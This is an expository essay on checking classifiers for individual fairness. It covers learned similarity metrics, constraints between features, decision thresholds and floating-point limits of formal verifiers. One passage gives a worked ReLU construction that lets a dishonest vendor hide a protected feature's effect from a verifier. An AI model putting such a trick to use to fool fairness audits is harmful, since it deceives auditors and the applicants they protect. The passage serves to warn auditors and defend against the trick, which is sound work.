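Few tasks have an accepted metric. *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data* (Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues, 2020) says that practitioners have dismissed individual fairness as impractical for that reason.

One solution is to ask people. Ilvento (2019), in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, assumes a fair-minded human arbiter who can judge who resembles whom but need not explain why. Putting a number on a distance is hard, so the arbiter mostly answers questions of the form "is A closer to B or to C?":

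1. Choose one person r as a reference point.
2. Sort everyone else by their distance from r, using only the easy questions.
3. Ask for actual distances at a few places in the sorted list and fill in the rest.
4. Set the distance between x and y to |d(r, x) − d(r, y)|.

If x is 0.3 from the reference point r and y is 0.5 from r, the method estimates that x and y are 0.2 apart. The true distance can't be smaller, by the triangle inequality, but it could be as large as 0.8. Ilvento observes that underestimates are safe, because a model that is fair under the smaller distances is also fair under the true ones. Using several reference points and keeping the largest estimate is more accurate, but sorting 1,000 people takes about 9,000 comparisons per reference point, or 25 hours at ten seconds each.

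Extending the metric to people the arbiter has never seen weakens the guarantee. Under certain assumptions about what an algorithm can learn, Ilvento proves that the learned metric noticeably overestimates the distance for at most a chosen share of random pairs, say 1%. That isn't enough for a global certificate, because if only one random pair in 200 is truly similar, the metric could overestimate the distance for every similar pair and still meet the 1% limit. The main results also assume a single arbiter, or several who always agree. A second version allows noisy answers and answers of "too close to call", but still doesn't allow arbiters to disagree.

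Mukherjee and colleagues learn a Mahalanobis metric from examples. Their first method, FACE, takes groups whose members should count as similar, finds the directions along which the members differ most, and ignores those directions when measuring distance. The second, EXPLORE, takes pairs labelled as comparable or not and fits the metric so that comparable pairs are close together.

FACE depends on well-chosen groups. If the members of a group also differ in ways that matter for the task, FACE's error bound contains a term that more data can't remove. The term is 1/(R − 1), where R is the ratio of the sensitive variation to all other variation within the groups. If R is 5, the term is 0.25. In the worst case, an error of that size gives two people a learned distance of 0.5 when their true distance is 0 and their records are 1 apart. A verifier with epsilon set to 0.2 would therefore never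 compare them.

A learned metric also ignores only the kinds of difference that its examples contain. In a test on word representations, Mukherjee and colleagues gave FACE 1,200 popular baby names to treat as alike. The best version of the metric removed five of seven racist, sexist or ageist associations, but the association of male words with maths and female words with the arts remained.

For the Adult data, Mukherjee and colleagues labelled pairs of people without human judges. They treated two people as comparable if they were of opposite gender and in the same income class, and as incomparable if their income classes differed. This makes recorded income the standard for who deserves similar treatment, so if employers underpaid women, the metric will reflect that. They then removed the direction that best predicts gender, following Yurochkin and colleagues, who developed SenSR. Benussi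 and colleagues use the same idea. Removing this direction can discard too much. If men in the data work longer hours, the metric ignores part of any difference in hours, even for a decision in which hours matter.

The metric did help in training. With SenSR, predictions were consistent across marital status for 96.6% of people, compared with 84.8% after ordinary training, but balanced accuracy fell from 82.9% to 79.4%. This is reasonable evidence that the metric captured something real, because the consistency score doesn't depend on the metric.

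### People who cannot exist

Verifiers usually let every feature vary freely within its range, so they also check combinations of features that no real person could have. *Fairness of Classifiers in the Presence of Constraints between Features* (Cooper and Bousdira, 2026) gives the example of a bonus rule with three yes-or-no columns: male, female and goals achieved. The rule pays anyone who is male and met their goals, or female and met their goals. A verifier that changes only the "male" column compares a man who met his goals with someone who also met them but is neither male nor female, and reports an unfair pair. But everyone in the example is either male or female, so the rule pays everyone who met their goals.

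As with any relaxation, the impossible people can cause false alarms in a flip test or an epsilon-delta test, but not false certificates. They are often easy to exclude by adding constraints to a solver. John and colleagues note that linear constraints from domain knowledge leave the form of their optimisation problem unchanged, although they report no experiments with them. For example, "male + female = 1" is already linear, and "only employed people can be on maternity leave" becomes "leave ≤ employed", with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The solver has to apply each constraint to both people being compared. Tools that compute ranges over boxes benefit less, because a box that contains valid people usually contains impossible ones too.

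Cooper and Bousdira prove that the flip test remains coNP-complete with constraints. If both the classifier and the constraints can be written as logical formulas, a single call to a SAT solver, a program for problems like 3-SAT, is enough to decide the test.

However, constraints can leave a person without a valid counterpart, and the flip test then misses discrimination. In another of their examples, a company lets employees work from home if they have recently taken parental leave, except for part-time employees who took leave both before and after the birth. The rule doesn't mention sex, so it passes the test. But company policy requires women who give birth to take both kinds of leave and doesn't allow men who work part time to take both. Every man who took leave can therefore work from home, while a woman who took leave can do so only if she works full time.

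To catch such cases, Cooper and Bousdira look at the explanations for a decision. An explanation is a minimal set of a person's feature values that guarantees the decision for every valid person who shares them. They discard an explanation if another one covers all the same people and more. A decision is fair if at least one remaining explanation contains no protected feature. When the company turns down a part-time woman who took leave, the only explanation left is that she is a woman and works part time, so the decision is unfair.

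This definition is probably much harder to check. The flip test requires a condition to hold for all pairs, whereas the new definition requires every person to have an explanation that survives comparison with every rival explanation. Ruling out a rival means finding another person. Cooper and Bousdira place the problem in a complexity class three levels above coNP, but they haven't proved that it is that hard. If no constraint links protected features to unprotected ones, the new definition agrees with the flip test, and one call to a SAT solver is enough to check it.

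Verification under constraints assumes that the constraints are known in advance. Inferring them from data is riskier. Suppose nobody over 75 in the data works more than 50 hours a week, and the auditor adds this as a rule. The certificate then doesn't cover an applicant over 75 who does. Checking only the recorded people is easy, since 1,000 records form only 499,500 pairs. But few records are likely to have a near-identical match of the other sex, so a model could pass mainly for lack of comparisons. People with unusual records lose protection. A lender can reduce this risk by checking each new applicant against the constraints and having a person handle the exceptions.

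### From scores to decisions

A small bound on the difference between similar applicants' predicted probabilities doesn't guarantee them the same decision. With a cut-off of 0.5, applicants at 0.495 and 0.505 receive different decisions.

Requiring equal decisions for all similar pairs is no solution, because no useful classifier can satisfy it. Suppose that the score is continuous, that one can move between any two valid inputs without a jump, and that applicant A scores above the cut-off and applicant B below it. Then for every positive epsilon, some similar pair gets different decisions:

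1. Draw a path from A to B through the input space.
2. Mark points along the path, starting with A and ending with B, so that each is within epsilon of the next. A finite number is enough under any of the usual metrics.
3. The bank approves A and rejects B, so somewhere along the path it approves one point and rejects the next. Those two applicants are an unfair pair.

The proof does not require the score to be continuous, so it covers every classifier that approves some people and rejects others. In the loan example with h = 0 and a cut-off of 0.5, two applicants whose savings differ by 0.1 have probabilities of 0.45 and 0.50, and only the second gets the loan.

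The flip test avoids this problem because its similar pairs don't form chains. Each person is similar only to their own counterparts, so a useful model can pass.

A bound on probabilities still protects people whose scores aren't close to the cut-off. With delta = 0.01, the bank can approve applicants at 0.505 or above, reject those below 0.495 and have a person review the rest. Two similar applicants then never get opposite automatic decisions, because that would require their probabilities to differ by more than 0.01. One of them may still get a loan automatically while the other waits for a review. This only works if the bound is tight. With the average of 0.848 that Benussi and colleagues found for ordinary Adult networks, the bank would have to review nearly everyone.

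When the score sets a price, a certificate that limits the difference in scores between similar applicants also limits the difference in what they pay. If each percentage point of probability changes the interest rate by 0.1 percentage points, a certificate with delta = 0.01 keeps the rates of similar applicants within 0.1 percentage points of each other.

### Proofs in exact arithmetic

Most verifiers assume exact real arithmetic, but deployed networks use floating-point numbers, which are rounded to a limited number of digits. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* points out that a complete verifier's guarantee holds only if the network computes with unlimited precision and the verifier is reliable. It exploits rounding errors to build networks that mislead such a verifier.

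Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found misclassified images within a tolerance that a complete MILP verifier had certified as safe, without changing the network's weights. They darkened an image until the verifier could only just certify it, then used the verifier to find the image within the tolerance that was closest to being misclassified. They made random changes of about 2 × 10⁻⁷ to that image until rounding errors changed the network's answer. The same network also gave slightly different outputs depending on the hardware and the algorithm used to run it, so a certificate may hold on one system and fail on another.

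Rounding errors rarely matter for networks that nobody has tampered with. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a formally verified robustness certifier that calculates with exact fractions. For normally trained networks, Murray found false certificates only at tolerances between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. A search at the standard tolerances found none among ordinary test images. Because these errors are so small, an auditor could protect an epsilon-delta certificate by adding a small allowance to the certified bound.

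An adversary who controls the weights can make the errors much larger. Murray added a million to every unit in the last hidden layer of a network that recognises handwritten digits, and cancelled the effect in the output layer. The network's accuracy barely changed, and the certifier still passed 9,549 of 10,000 test images. For 24 of those, Murray found a nearby image that the network classified differently. The same change to a network that classifies colour photographs produced 370 false certificates, 7.9% of those issued.

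These experiments concern robustness, but a dishonest vendor could use the same trick against a flip test. Take the score

ReLU(x1 + 1,000,000·s) − ReLU(1,000,000·s)

with x1 between 0 and 1. In exact arithmetic it always equals x1, so a verifier will prove that s has no effect. Single-precision numbers near a million are 1/16 apart, however. With s = 1, an applicant with x1 = 0.48 has an intermediate sum of 1,000,000.48, which the computer rounds to 1,000,000.5, so the score becomes 0.5. With s = 0 the score stays at 0.48. If the cut-off is 0.5, flipping s changes the decision for everyone with x1 between about 0.47 and 0.5.

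Murray also offers a remedy for robustness certificates, which is to bound how far rounding can move the network's outputs and certify an input only if its margin can absorb that error as well. This takes milliseconds per input and loses few certificates on most of the networks tested. Jia and Rinard suggest quantised networks, which avoid floating-point arithmetic. Verifying the program code directly would also close the gap, but current tools struggle with it. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), the most successful configuration answered 375 of 912 problems correctly and 69 incorrectly. On the rest, it ran out of memory, failed or gave no verdict.

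### The value of an unfair pair

Once an auditor has confirmed an unfair pair on the deployed program, rounding doesn't invalidate the finding. It is also easier to agree that two particular people are similar than to agree on a metric for everyone. Few people would object to comparing two applicants who differ only in race, as in the pair John and colleagues found in their income model.

John and colleagues acknowledge that one pair may not be enough for a real investigation. They suggest narrowing the permitted range of each feature and running the verifier again to find the parts of the input space where the model is fair. But their verifier can't find regions where the model treats everyone unfairly.
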